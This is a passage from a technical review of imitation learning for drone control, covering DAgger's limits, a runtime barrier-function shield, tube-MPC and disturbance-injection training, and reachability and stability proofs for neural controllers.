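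More training on recordings can widen the gap. In *Lao Siji* (2026), longer training of this kind gave a driving policy the lowest offline error among related variants but also added the most at-fault failures. *LaWanle* (2026) notes that a common offline score rewards driving models for extrapolating the car's own motion. Developers can check a policy like *Aero-VPA*'s for this before any flight by comparing its error with that of a program that repeats the last command.

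### DAgger helps once, then stalls

Lee next collected data with DAgger. The expert labeled the learner's flights and took over when the drone came too close to a trunk, flew too low, strayed from its path or stopped making progress. Each round had 201 training missions. The table shows how the resulting policies flew without the expert.

| Training | Median offline error | Missions completed |
|---|---|---|
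| Behavior cloning, main version | 0.02 m/s | 0 of 60 |
| DAgger, one round | not reported | 38 of 180 (21.1%) |
| DAgger, two rounds | not reported | 23 of 180 (12.8%) |
| Three rounds, last command withheld | not reported | 20 of 180 (11.1%) |
| Three rounds, last command and velocity withheld | 0.31 m/s | 24 of 180 (13.3%) |
| Three rounds, state dropout | 0.04 m/s | 28 of 180 (15.6%) |
| Three rounds, keyframe weighting | 0.03 m/s | 28 of 180 (15.6%) |

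The first round clearly helped. On the 60 missions that both policies flew, the DAgger policy completed 12 and the cloned policy none. The second round seems to have made the policy worse, but each version was trained only once, and another run could reverse the order. There is stronger evidence that later rounds brought no large improvement, because none of the five later policies beat the first.

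During data collection, the drone's success rate rose from 74% to 83% and then 94%. These figures mainly reflect how well the expert rescued the policy, because the policy controlled only about half of the flight time in the first round and 64% in the third. In the situations the policies reached, their median error stayed near 0.5 m/s, and DAgger's bound guarantees little when errors are that large.

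The camera's 73-degree view may explain part of the plateau. Only 3.7% of the expert's own commands pointed outside the view or toward a place without valid depth, but the figure rose to 34% in the situations that the first DAgger policy reached. The expert chose those commands from its map, but the policy, like the forest drone of 2012, could not see what lay there.

### Four attempts to remove the shortcut

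Without the last command as an input, the DAgger policy again copied the measured velocity. Without either the last command or the measured velocity, it finally used the image and the goal, and swapping either one changed its command by more than 0.4 m/s. But it fit the expert poorly, and an internal forecast still gave it a little information about the last command.

State dropout replaced the velocity and the last command with their average values in half of the training frames, to force the network to learn from the image as well. *ChauffeurNet* (2018) had used a related method for a self-driving car. But both inputs are always present in flight, and swapping the last command still changed the drone policy's output by 0.83 m/s.

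Keyframe weighting gives more weight to moments when the expert changes course, because copying fails there. If e is the difference between the last command and the next, in meters per second, each frame has the weight

min(1 + e/0.1, 10)

A frame with the typical difference of 0.02 m/s has a weight of 1.2, while one with a difference of 0.5 m/s has a weight of 6. This weighting did not remove the shortcut either. The last three policies in the table completed similar numbers of missions even though their offline errors differ by a factor of ten, so offline error was a poor guide to flight performance.

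Lee did not test the remedies proposed in the earlier research. Wen and colleagues train a second network to recover the previous command from the policy's internal representation, and they penalize the policy when the second network succeeds. The second network also receives the correct next command, so the penalty applies only to information about the previous command that the next command does not already contain. De Haan and colleagues train one network to act with many subsets of its inputs, then use test runs or questions to the expert to find which subset works. Both methods improved results in simulated control tasks, but neither paper includes a drone test.

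*Workspace Models* (2026) still lists causal confusion and copycat behavior as risks for robot policies that use their history. *BPP* (2026) asks whether newer practices such as action chunking reduce these problems. *Aero-VPA*'s policy predicted 16 commands at a time and still repeated its last command, but this is a weak test of chunking because a new prediction replaced the old one after about 33 milliseconds.

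### How the runtime shield works

Lee then added a runtime shield without changing the policies. The shield is a separate program that checks each command before it reaches PX4, and it uses no map and has no trained parts. Its first component is a memory that stores the positions of surfaces within 10 m of the drone that appeared in depth images from the last 15 seconds, so a trunk stays in memory after it leaves the image.

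The second component limits how fast the drone may approach these surfaces, using the idea of a control barrier function. Such a function, h, is zero or positive when the vehicle is safe and negative when it is not. As *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) describes, a controller can enforce safety by allowing only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from danger, h may fall quickly. Near the boundary it may fall only slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all.

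In Lee's shield, h is the distance from the drone's center to a remembered point, minus 0.55 m. The rate at which h falls is the speed of approach, so the rule becomes a speed limit. For positive h, in meters and seconds,

approach speed ≤ min(1.5h, √(6h))

Suppose a trunk is straight ahead at 0.95 m, so h is 0.4 m and the limit is 0.6 m/s. If the policy commands 2 m/s forward and 1 m/s sideways, the shield reduces the forward part to 0.6 m/s and leaves the sideways part unchanged, so the drone can move past the trunk.

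The third component limits horizontal speed to 0.7 m/s whenever the drone moves in a direction the camera cannot see, unless the drone is retracing its own path. In the example, the corrected command points 59 degrees to the side, outside the camera's view, so the shield slows the whole horizontal movement to 0.7 m/s.

If the drone still comes within 0.45 m of a remembered point, the shield takes control and backs it up at most 1 m along the path it has just flown. It then turns the drone toward the next waypoint and moves it forward for a second. The shield gives the same forward push when the drone has made almost no progress for five seconds, because a policy that repeats its last command could otherwise keep the drone at rest.

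### Why the shield cannot guarantee safety

*Aero-VPA* proves that h never becomes negative if it starts at zero or above, but only for one motionless point and a drone that follows every command exactly and instantly. The simulated drone responded after a delay of 0.24 seconds and then approached the commanded velocity with a lag of 0.5 seconds. If it were flying at 1.2 m/s when ordered to stop, the delay would carry it about 29 cm and the lag another 60 cm. The shield therefore checks the rule at the position the drone should reach 0.4 seconds later, which covers the delay but not all of the lag.

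The proof also leaves out conflicts between obstacles. The shield corrects a command for one remembered point at a time, so a correction that avoids one trunk can turn the drone toward another. It makes two passes over the 24 nearest points, but the final command may still violate some limits. It also does not recheck the limits after slowing a movement outside the camera's view. The shield sets no limit for trunks that the camera never saw or that the memory has dropped.

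Many barrier filters handle several obstacles by solving an optimization problem to find the allowed command closest to the original, but there may be no allowed command. *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026) points out that constraints a drone could meet with unlimited acceleration can become impossible to meet when its acceleration is limited. For example, a drone flying at 5 m/s that can brake at no more than 5 m/s² needs 2.5 m to stop, so it cannot avoid hitting a wall 2 m ahead by braking.

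A proof may also cover only a simplified drone. Filters often certify an acceleration that a separate controller has to produce. According to *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026), the certificate holds for the simplified model but not for the quadrotor that flies. The paper derives a barrier for the full equations of motion, with thrust and torques as the commands.

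Barrier filters have worked on real drones. In *Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions* (2025), a quadrotor given a constant 1 m/s command flew through a cluttered hallway and hovered when it reached a dead end. It met all the original constraints, although their combined value sometimes fell slightly below zero, which the paper attributes to modeling errors and changing observations. *Embedded Safe Reactive Navigation for Multirotors Systems using Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a filter that runs on PX4 microcontrollers and has the camera's field of view as one of its constraints.

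A memory of fixed points is not enough to handle moving obstacles. Lee's shield would record a walking person as a trail of fixed points, without predicting the next step. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) notes that several camera-based filters assume a static world, and describes a filter, trained on color images, that accounts for obstacle motion.

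### Fewer crashes, more timeouts

The table shows how the policy from the first DAgger round flew the same 180 missions without and with the shield.

| Ending | Without shield | With shield |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 38 (21.1%) | 94 (52.2%) |
| Crashed into a trunk or the ground | 130 (72.2%) | 40 (22.2%) |
| Ran out of time | 5 (2.8%) | 42 (23.3%) |
| No decision for half a second | 7 (3.9%) | 4 (2.2%) |

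The gain is far too large to be chance variation between missions. The five other DAgger policies also completed 30 to 34 percentage points more missions with the shield. In the densest forests, where trunks stood about 3.5 m apart, the first-round policy completed 28 of 60 missions with the shield and 4 without it. Across all the forests, however, it failed 12 missions with the shield that it had completed without it, and crashed in 8 where it had not crashed without it.

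The missions that ran out of time were slow, averaging 0.85 m/s, but reached a median of 71% of their waypoints. They spent 25 seconds subject to the limit on unseen directions, compared with 11 seconds for successful missions. Lee suggests that turning the camera before moving sideways might save some of this time. For a real drone, running out of time is usually better than crashing, but it still uses up the battery without completing the task.

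The drone flew slowly in these tests. With the shield, it averaged 1.18 m/s, although the expert's demonstrations had speed limits of 3 to 7 m/s. The shield would have less time to act at higher speeds, and these tests do not show how many crashes it would still prevent.

### A shield that backed into trees

Lee developed the shield on 36 of the 180 test missions. The first version raised completed missions from 7 to 12 and reduced crashes from 27 to 11, but 10 of those 11 crashes happened while the shield was flying the drone. Eight of those 10 were collisions with trunks beside or behind the camera. In a separate run of the same missions without the shield, none of the 25 collisions was with a trunk behind the camera.

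The first version retreated at 0.5 m/s without applying the barrier to its own commands. The second retreats at 0.3 m/s, applies the barrier to the retreat, and turns toward the waypoint if the way back is blocked. With the second version, the drone completed 20 of the 36 missions and crashed in 9. The shield was still in control in 7 of those crashes, but now in 6 of those 7 the drone hit a trunk that was in view. The shield did not necessarily cause every crash, since it often took over when the drone was already in trouble.

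The first version had also slowed the drone whenever the policy's internal forecasts seemed uncertain, as measured by the disagreement between five small prediction networks. This limit was active for 18 seconds per mission and contributed to 12 timeouts, so Lee switched it off. A separate emergency brake used the same measure. Lee traced 27 crashes without the shield in detail, and the brake was not active in the last second before any of them. All five networks receive the same encoded image, so their predictions can agree even if the encoding has missed something unfamiliar.

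Using test missions to improve the shield could have inflated its results. But the first-round policy completed 52.1% of the 144 missions not used in the revision, almost the same share as for all 180. Those 144 missions took place in the same 36 forests as the rest, so they are only a partial check.

It is also unclear how much the learned policy contributed once the shield was in place. Without the shield, its success rate ranged from 11% to 21% depending on the training, but with it all six versions completed between 43% and 52% of missions, and none differed significantly from the first. Lee proposes testing this by replacing the policy with a simple program that flies straight toward the next waypoint at about 1.2 m/s, but has not yet done so.

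## Demonstrations that include recovery from disturbances

Lee's shield corrected unsafe commands in flight but left the policy unchanged. Developers can instead put the corrections into the training data. Noise injection adds some situations that need correction, but many of its random pushes do not put the drone in danger.

Two methods choose the extra situations deliberately. Tube MPC imitation, developed at MIT, estimates how far a disturbance can move the drone off its path and labels states at that limit. MPC-SafeGIL pushes the expert toward obstacles and records how it escapes.

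### A tube around the planned path

Tagliabue, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Demonstration-Efficient Guided Policy Search via Imitation of Robust Tube MPC*, trained a network to imitate a form of MPC that allows for disturbances up to a stated size. Tagliabue and How (2023), in *Efficient Deep Learning of Robust Policies from MPC*, extended the method to acrobatics. The basic version describes the drone's motion near hover by

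xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + wₜ

Here x is the state and u the command, and the matrices A and B describe the vehicle. The disturbance w can take any value within the stated limit. The controller plans as if w were zero, which gives a planned state x̄ and a planned command ū. The command it sends to the drone is

u = ū + K(x − x̄)

where the fixed matrix K turns the deviation from the plan into a correction. The tube is a region around the planned state. If the drone is inside it at one step, it will also be inside at the next, whatever the disturbance does within its limit.

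Suppose a drone receives a sideways velocity command ten times a second, with a correction of 2 m/s for every meter of deviation. Each command then removes 20% of the deviation. If wind moves the drone by up to 2 cm per step, the deviation never grows beyond 10 cm, because at that distance the correction also moves the drone 2 cm per step.

The plan must leave room for the tube. If the drone must stay within 1 m of a corridor's center, the planned path must stay within 0.9 m of it. The correction can use up to 0.2 m/s, so if the sideways speed limit is 1 m/s, the plan can use only 0.8 m/s. In general, the planned states must lie in X ⊖ Z and the planned commands in U ⊖ KZ, where X and U are the sets of allowed states and commands, Z is the tube, KZ is the set of possible corrections, and ⊖ shrinks the first set by the size of the second.

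### Extra labels without extra flights

The same formula gives a label for any state inside the tube. In the example, if the plan is to fly straight ahead, the label for a drone 10 cm to the right of its path is 0.2 m/s to the left. Computing the label takes only a multiplication and an addition, without a new optimization or flight. The expert would make a new plan from that state, so its command could differ slightly from the label, but in the model the label still keeps the drone inside the recorded plan's tube.

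The MIT controller uses eight state values, for position, velocity and tilt. The researchers approximate the tube by an eight-dimensional box. Their sparse version labels the center of each face, which gives 16 extra states per time step, and their dense version labels all 256 corners. At ten steps a second, a seven-second demonstration yields 1,120 extra labels with the sparse version and 17,920 with the dense one.

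Tagliabue and How tested the method on a simulated figure-eight with a steady push equal to 25% to 30% of the drone's weight. They had designed the expert to handle pushes of up to 35%. A flight succeeded if the drone stayed within all its limits on position, speed and tilt.

| Training method | Success under wind | Demonstrations until average success first reached 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 0% | never |
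| DAgger | 97.6% | never |
| Behavior cloning, random forces in training | 98.7% | 15 |
| DAgger, random forces in training | 99.1% | 20 |
| Behavior cloning, extra labels close to the path | 53.5% | never |
| Behavior cloning, sparse tube labels | 99.9% | 1 |
| DAgger, sparse tube labels | 100% | 1 |

The fifth row shows that it matters where the extra labeled states are. That version used as many labels as the sparse tube version, calculated in the same way, but its states came from a region only 5% as wide as the tube. When the only disturbance was an error in the assumed drag, plain behavior cloning also reached 100%, although it needed 18 demonstrations.

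Training took 3.8 seconds with sparse tube labels, 114 seconds with dense ones and 10.8 seconds for DAgger with random forces. The number of demonstrations matters more than saving seven seconds over DAgger, because Tagliabue and How could collect a single one on a real drone in calm air. The network trained on it then flew with a hanging load and a drag board, which the demonstration had not included.

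### Flights with wind, loads and a flip

For the first real flights, Tagliabue and colleagues trained a network on one simulated demonstration, and the drone flew a figure-eight at up to 3 m/s past three leaf blowers. The later study compared several controllers on a circle flown at up to 3.5 m/s, with position limits close to the circle. The table gives average horizontal distances, and the last column shows a network trained on one demonstration with sparse tube labels.

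| Disturbance | Ordinary MPC, from the circle | Tube MPC, from the circle | Network, from tube MPC's path |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 cm | 27 cm | 4 cm |
| 250 g hanging load | 21 cm | 31 cm | 7 cm |
| Hanging load and wind | 19 cm | 29 cm | 4 cm |
| Drag board and wind | 22 cm | 34 cm | 6 cm |

Ordinary MPC broke the position limits when the drone carried the load in wind. Tube MPC and the network trained on it kept within the limits in every test, but strayed farther from the circle than ordinary MPC because the tube kept the plan away from the limits. On figure-eights with no disturbance or nearby limits, ordinary and tube MPC both strayed by 14 cm on average. A network trained by DAgger with random forces did about as well on the circle as the tube-trained one, but needed 20 demonstrations. These averages come from only a few laps per controller.

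Staying within the limits did not make the flights accurate. With the hanging load and no wind, the average height error was 56 cm for both ordinary and tube MPC.

For a flip, a fixed K is no longer good enough, so Tagliabue and How used a second MPC to make the corrections. Because solving it for every extra state would be slow, they calculated once per time step how a small change in the state would change the command, and used the result as a temporary K. After two demonstrations and about 100 seconds of training, a real drone flipped successfully five times in a row. It also succeeded in all three attempts with a hanging load and all three with a drag board. For those six flights, however, the researchers had strengthened the attitude controller below the network.

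In simulation, networks trained this way completed every test flip without breaking a limit. Networks trained with DAgger and random forces still failed in about 1% of windy flips after 200 demonstrations. But the tube-trained networks followed the planned flip loosely, and without wind their tracking cost was more than four times the expert's.

### When the copy inherits the expert's guarantee

The guarantee that the drone stays in the tube applies to the expert, because it assumes that the drone receives exactly the command ū + K(x − x̄), which a network only approximates. Tagliabue and How count the network's errors as part of the disturbance w, but they do not show that these errors stay within the limit on w. They also estimate the tube's size from simulated runs and leave certificates for the network to future work.

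In the corridor example, suppose the wind pushes the drone 1.5 cm per step, out of the 2 cm allowed. The network's command must then be wrong by no more than 0.05 m/s, which moves the drone the remaining 0.5 cm. If it is wrong by 0.1 m/s, the deviation can grow to 12.5 cm, and a drone whose planned path is 0.9 m from the center can end up 2.5 cm beyond the limit.

The MIT figures leave little room for such errors. A push of 30% of the drone's weight leaves 5% of the design limit for everything else. Near hover, a tilt error of about 3 degrees acting in the same direction as the push would use that up.

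In *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018) state that the expert's guarantee also covers the network if the network's command differs from the expert's by at most a set amount, here called η, in every state the vehicle reaches. Their MPC, like that of Alsmeier and colleagues, tolerates command errors up to η. A low average error is not enough, because a single error larger than η breaks the condition.

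They check the condition on simulated runs from random starting states. The network controls each run until the system reaches a region where a simple controller is known to be safe. A run passes only if the difference from the expert stays within η at every step. If a share m of p runs passes, then with confidence 1 − δ the true pass rate is at least

m − √(ln(2/δ) / 2p)

This formula requires about 26,500 runs without a failure to show a pass rate of 99% with 99% confidence. It is cautious, and an exact calculation for the same case requires only 459 runs. Either number is feasible in simulation. But the result holds only for the chosen distribution of starting states and for a vehicle that behaves as the model predicts, and one run in a hundred could still fail the check.

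A check of every possible state is much harder. *Safe and Fast Tracking on a Robot Manipulator* (2019), which applies the same idea to a robot arm, relies on statistics for this reason. *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* (2025) and Alsmeier and colleagues replace the statistics with a condition on the training data. Let L be the most by which the expert's command can change per unit of change in the state, and let L′ be the same limit for the network. If the network's error on its training data is at most e, the total error stays within η wherever the nearest training state is no farther away than

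(η − e) / (L + L′)

The two states must also lie in the same region of smooth expert behavior. In the corridor example, if η is 0.05 m/s, e is 0.01 m/s and the limits are 2 and 3 m/s per meter, every state must have a training state within 8 mm. Covering the 20 cm width of the tube then takes 13 training states. If all eight state values of the MIT controller needed the same resolution, a grid would contain about 816 million states for each planned position. Sixteen states on the faces of the tube are useful training data, but far too few for such a certificate.

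A complete check is possible for a small system. *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2022) describes a network that imitates a tube MPC for an electrical power converter. The expert tolerates command errors of up to 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the study concludes that the network's error stays within this tolerance. Engineers normally reserve such a tolerance for distortion caused by the converter's switching. If the network's error uses all of it, the guarantee no longer covers that distortion.

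### Pushing the expert toward a crash

The MIT drones followed a given path and did not have to detect obstacles. Qiu, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection*, trained a small Crazyflie quadrotor to find its way between obstacles using eight distance sensors and its measured horizontal velocity. The expert was an MPC that knew the drone's exact state and all obstacle positions in a simulator. Their method, MPC-SafeGIL, collects data as follows:

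1. The expert calculates its command for the current state.
2. The software simulates 1,000 possible command sequences for the next two seconds. It selects the 100 that stay farthest from the obstacles and combines them into one escape sequence.
3. It looks at the first command of that sequence and chooses a push in the opposite direction.
4. The simulated drone executes the expert's command plus the push, while the computer records the expert's original command as the label.

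The drone's commands are tilt angles of up to 10 degrees, and the push has a random strength of up to 5 degrees. If the expert tilts the drone 8 degrees to the right to avoid a pillar and the push is 5 degrees to the left, the drone tilts only 3 degrees to the right and gets closer to the pillar than the expert intended. The label remains 8 degrees, and the next labels show how the expert steers away from the pillar from there.

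The most harmful push is the one that cancels the best escape, because both act through the same commands. Qiu and colleagues derive this rule for vehicles whose motion depends linearly on the command. They also compared the sampled pushes for a simple simulated car with those from a much more thorough calculation and reported a low mean squared error of 0.19. But both methods always pushed the car at 0.5 rad/s, either left or right, so each disagreement has a squared error of 1. The sampled push is therefore a useful approximation of the worst case, although it had the wrong direction in about 19% of the states.

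### Results in simulation and on the Crazyflie

| Crazyflie test | Behavior cloning | MPC-SafeGIL |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 100 starting positions | 41% | 73% |
| Same obstacle layout with the real drone, 12 starting positions | 3 of 12 (25%) | 9 of 12 (75%) |

If the two policies were equally good, a difference as large as 9 against 3 would occur in only about 4% of tests, so MPC-SafeGIL probably did help. The evidence for a gap between simulation and reality is weaker. Qiu and colleagues point out that behavior cloning did worse on the real drone than in simulation while MPC-SafeGIL did not, but a policy that succeeds 41% of the time would complete three or fewer of 12 flights about one time in five.

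A single crash provides better evidence of a difference between the simulator and the real drone or its surroundings. When the cloned policy was restarted in the simulator from just before the collision, it avoided the obstacle. The cloned policy also repeatedly backed away from an obstacle correctly but then kept flying backward, even when a way forward opened up. Its training data contained few examples of backward flight, whereas the pushed expert had often needed to retreat and start again.

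The quadrotor tests do not show whether the direction of the pushes mattered, because Qiu and colleagues did not fly a policy trained with random pushes. Their simulations of a four-legged robot and a race car suggest that it did. Random noise did not help the four-legged robot avoid obstacles, but MPC-SafeGIL did. On a track not used in training, the race car drove an average of 68 m with MPC-SafeGIL and 49 m with bell-curve random noise.

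The race car also had fewer collisions with MPC-SafeGIL alone than with behavior cloning combined with a safety filter. The filter often could not save a car that was already heading for the edge of the track at high speed. Adding the filter to MPC-SafeGIL reduced collisions further.

### What each method needs and what it costs

Tube MPC requires a limit on the disturbance and a vehicle model accurate enough to design the correction. In flight, the network needs an estimate of the drone's full state. If the wind exceeds the limit, even the expert's guarantee no longer holds.

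MPC-SafeGIL needs a fast simulator that contains the obstacles, but it doesn't need an estimate of the wind or equations for the vehicle. Developers also have to set the maximum strength of the push. For the four-legged robot, raising it from 30% to 70% of the command range reduced collisions from 37% to 19%. If the push is too strong, the expert ends up in states it can't recover from, where its labels are of little use.

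Qiu and colleagues do not claim a guarantee, and their sensors would make it hard to pass the test that Hertneck and colleagues proposed. Two scenes can give the learner the same readings but need different commands, as with the tree hidden behind another tree.

The drawback of tube MPC is the space it reserves, which added 12 cm to the average error on the undisturbed circle. Assuming a larger disturbance makes the tube wider, and the controller may then be unable to plan a path through a narrow gap. In the corridor example, the drone could not plan a path through a gap that left its center less than 20 cm of room.

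MPC-SafeGIL does not reserve any space, and it raised the success rate in the obstacle tests. Qiu and colleagues do not report the quadrotor's flight times or path lengths, so we can't tell whether the method makes it fly slower or take longer routes. Collecting the data is riskier than with tube MPC, which needs only one ordinary flight, because MPC-SafeGIL pushes the expert toward obstacles. That is reasonable in a simulator but could destroy a real drone.

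## Proofs about a copied quadrotor controller

The tube guarantee applies to the MPC expert, and it extends to the network that copies the expert only if the network's error stays small in every state. Reachability analysis examines the trained network itself, so it can prove a flight safe even where the network and the expert disagree. For each time step, it calculates a set containing every state the drone could reach from the allowed starting states under the allowed disturbances. If none of these sets touches an obstacle, no flight within those limits can hit one at those time steps.

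*Reach-SDP* (Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020) applied this method to a small network that imitates MPC on a simulated quadrotor. The network learned from 4,531 pairs of states and MPC commands. It has two hidden layers of 32 neurons, receives the drone's position and velocity, and commands pitch, roll and thrust ten times a second. In the test, the drone starts 30 cm from a position limit and flies toward it at 0.95 m/s. The proof shows that from any start within about 5 cm of this position and 1 cm/s of this velocity, the drone stays within the limit and is inside a target region after 10 steps, or one second.

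However, the published limits contradict each other. From the center of the starting area, the drone has to move at least 1.2 m sideways within that second, but the paper lists a speed limit of 1 m/s in each direction. The proof can therefore cover the wall and the target, but not this speed limit.

The vehicle model is also very simple. It has six state values instead of the usual 12, ignores drag and assumes the drone reaches any commanded tilt instantly. Loquercio and colleagues' quadrotor took 125 ms to tilt, longer than one step of the model. The sets also describe the drone only at the end of each step, and at 0.95 m/s it moves almost 10 cm during a step.

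### Bounding a network by hand

A reachability program first bounds the network's commands over the current set of states. It then uses the vehicle's equations to find a set that contains every possible next state, though the set may also include states the vehicle can't reach. The program repeats both calculations from that new set.

Suppose a drone is x meters from its target, with x between 0 and 1, and a network with two neurons commands its speed toward the target in m/s:

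y = max(0, 2x) − max(0, x − 0.5)

Interval arithmetic bounds each neuron separately. The first term lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so y must lie between 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and 2 − 0 = 2. The true range is 0 to 1.5. The first term reaches 2 only at x = 1, where the second is 0.5. The computed range is too wide because interval arithmetic allows x to be 1 in one neuron and 0 in the other.

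Linear bounds preserve the connection between the neurons. For x between 0 and 1, the first term is exactly 2x, and the second lies between x − 0.5 and 0.5x. Therefore

1.5x ≤ y ≤ x + 0.5

which gives the true range of 0 to 1.5. Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, use linear bounds of this kind. Hu and colleagues describe each neuron with quadratic inequalities, which gave tighter bounds in a comparison by Everett and colleagues but took much longer to compute.

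### How the slack accumulates

If the drone follows each command for half a second, its next distance from the target is x − 0.5y. The table shows the range of distances in meters. A negative number means the drone has passed the target.

| Step | True range | Interval arithmetic | Linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 | 0 to 0.25 | −1 to 1.25 | −0.25 to 0.25 |
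| 2 | 0 | −2.25 to 1.63 | −0.25 to 0 |
| 3 | 0 | −3.88 to 2.19 | −0.25 to 0 |

The drone always reaches its target within two steps. With interval arithmetic, the computed range of possible positions keeps widening because each step starts from the previous overestimate. If a wall stands 0.5 m behind the target, this method cannot rule out a crash even at the first step. The linear bounds prove that the drone never reaches the wall, since their range stops changing after the second step. The failed proof with interval arithmetic is therefore not evidence that the drone is unsafe.

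Everett and colleagues measured this effect on a simple simulated system with two state values, controlled by a tiny network that copied MPC. They compared the area of each calculated set with that of the smallest box around simulated results. Analyzing the network and the system separately gave an area about 655,000 times as large. Linear bounds reduced this to about 1,600 times. Splitting the starting set into 16 pieces and analyzing each one reduced it to 35 times and took about a quarter of a second.

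They also bounded the quadrotor's motion over 12 steps, or 1.2 seconds of flight, which took 0.11 seconds to compute. The bounds allow for small disturbances and for measurement errors of up to 1 mm in position and 1 mm/s in velocity.

Splitting takes much more computation as the number of state values grows. Halving the range of each value gives 64 pieces for six values and 4,096 for 12. *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes* (2022) reports that a version of Everett and colleagues' program with uniform splitting ran out of time after 27 hours on the six-value quadrotor, even though the starting speeds varied by only 0.1 mm/s in either direction. *ReachLipBnB* (2022) applies a branch-and-bound method, which splits sets selectively, to 12 steps from the same starting set.

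### Larger models by 2026

The six-value quadrotor is still a standard test. In *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026), a network of the same size imitates an MPC that steers around two spherical obstacles.

The number of state values is only one source of difficulty. Everett and colleagues calculated bounds for a linear 270-value model of part of the International Space Station in about 25 seconds, but their bounds were looser for a small nonlinear system.

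*Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) proves that a controller for a ten-value quadrotor model is contracting throughout a stated region, meaning that it brings neighboring flight paths closer together. The controller has two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and the paper presents it as a certified design, not as a copy of an expert. In 100 simulated flights, some paths left the region and later returned, and the proof does not cover the time they spent outside it.

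*Closing the Loop* (2026) uses a quadrotor described by 12 values as a test problem, with a network of three layers of 64 neurons. The task is to prove that a drone starting within 0.4 m of zero along each axis will be between 0.94 and 1.06 m high after 50 steps, or five seconds. MonoRace's racing network also had three layers of 64 neurons, but it issued 500 commands a second, so five seconds of its flight would take 2,500 steps.

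### Stability certificates built into training

Reachability analysis usually covers a fixed number of steps, while a stability certificate can cover a flight of any length. The certificate uses a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the target, positive everywhere else and smaller after every step.

Suppose a drone commands a speed of tanh(x) toward its target every half second, where x is again the distance in meters and tanh is an S-shaped function common in neural networks. Within 1 m of the target, tanh(x) lies between 0.76x and x, so each step leaves between 50% and 62% of the previous distance. V = x² therefore falls at every step, so a drone that starts within 1 m of the target stays within 1 m and keeps getting closer for as long as it flies.

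Yin, Seiler and colleagues (2020), in *Imitation Learning with Stability and Safety Guarantees*, made such a certificate part of the training. They use V(x) = xᵀPx, where P is a matrix that the training also adjusts. The states with V ≤ 1 form an ellipsoid, which must lie within the safety limits. Training minimizes

η₁ × (imitation error) − η₂ × ln det(P⁻¹)

subject to the condition that V falls at every step inside the ellipsoid. The determinant det(P⁻¹) increases with the ellipsoid's volume, so a larger η₂ favors a larger safe region over a closer copy.

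One of their examples is a model airplane 5.5% the size of an airliner. Its state consists of the pitch rate and the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Raising η₂ from 5 to 20 enlarged the certified region but made the copy less accurate. Both copies had a larger certified region than the one calculated for the expert, a conventional linear controller.

The proof assumes that the vehicle's equations are linear and that the engineers know them exactly. But the airplane's safety limits allow angles of attack up to 2 radians, or 115 degrees. Wings stall far below this angle, so linear equations cannot describe a real airplane over the whole range. Yin and colleagues also set every bias (the constant added to a neuron's input) to zero, which restricts what the network can learn. By their estimate, doubling the number of neurons in a large network would increase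 the computation about 64-fold.

The training alternates between fitting the network and adjusting the certificate. In a pendulum example, Yin and colleagues stopped while the network and the certificate still differed slightly, so a strict proof needs a final check of the finished network. That check is easier because the weights no longer change.

### Statistical validation of copied MPC

Hertneck and colleagues use simulated flights to estimate how often the network's error stays within the amount their MPC can tolerate. This method works for nonlinear vehicles and any kind of network, but it leaves a stated chance of failure. Each flight counts as one sample, however many steps it has, because each state in a flight depends on the one before it.

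If a network fails validation, the engineers retrain it and test it again, but repeated testing weakens the stated confidence. At a 99% confidence level, an inadequate network has up to a 1% chance of passing. If engineers test ten such networks, the chance that at least one passes can be nearly 10%. They can correct for this by making each test stricter.

The simulator's model of the vehicle may also be wrong. *Safe and Fast Tracking on a Robot Manipulator* therefore divides the tolerated error between the model and the network. If the expert tolerates an error of 0.05 and the model can be wrong by up to 0.02, the network's error must stay below 0.03. Engineers still have to measure the real vehicle to establish the 0.02.

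### Copying the expert's slopes

In July 2026, a new framework combined methods for the shift that the learner causes and for uncertain vehicle dynamics. Aboudonia and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning*, address the learner's own shift with Taylor series imitation learning, a method from *TaSIL* (2022). The network has to match the expert's commands and also how these commands change with the state. For one recorded flight, the loss they use is

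maxₖ ‖Δₖ‖ + maxₖ ‖∂Δₖ/∂x‖

where Δₖ is the difference between the two policies' commands at step k. Because the formula takes the largest error instead of the average, many easy moments cannot hide one bad command.

The slopes can supply information that ordinary recordings lack. In the two-system example of Simchowitz and colleagues, both experts give the same commands whenever p is zero, but expert A's command u changes by −1.4 per unit of p and expert B's by +0.9. These slopes would therefore identify which expert a learner was copying. The impossibility theorem does not cover this case because it applies to learners that receive only recorded states and commands. Engineers can calculate the slopes if the expert is a smooth formula, but a human pilot cannot supply them.

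### Adaptive control and a margin for error

To handle uncertain dynamics, the framework adds an L1 adaptive controller. In the case study, this controller compares the drone's measured motion with a model's prediction 100 times a second, estimates the disturbance from the difference and subtracts a smoothed version of the estimate from the command. With the chosen smoothing filter, it cancels about 63% of a steady disturbance within 0.2 seconds and 95% within 0.6 seconds. It is less effective against changing disturbances. The simulated ones oscillate at 3 to 4 radians per second, and by the filter's formula, 51% to 62% of their amplitude would remain even if the estimate were perfect.

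Training therefore has to allow for the remaining error. Aboudonia and Hovakimyan assume a limit ρ on the Wasserstein distance between the planned state and the distribution of actual states. For a single planned state, this is the root-mean-square distance of the actual states from the planned one. A limit of 10 cm allows every flight to be 10 cm off, or one flight in 100 to be 1 m off if the others are exact.

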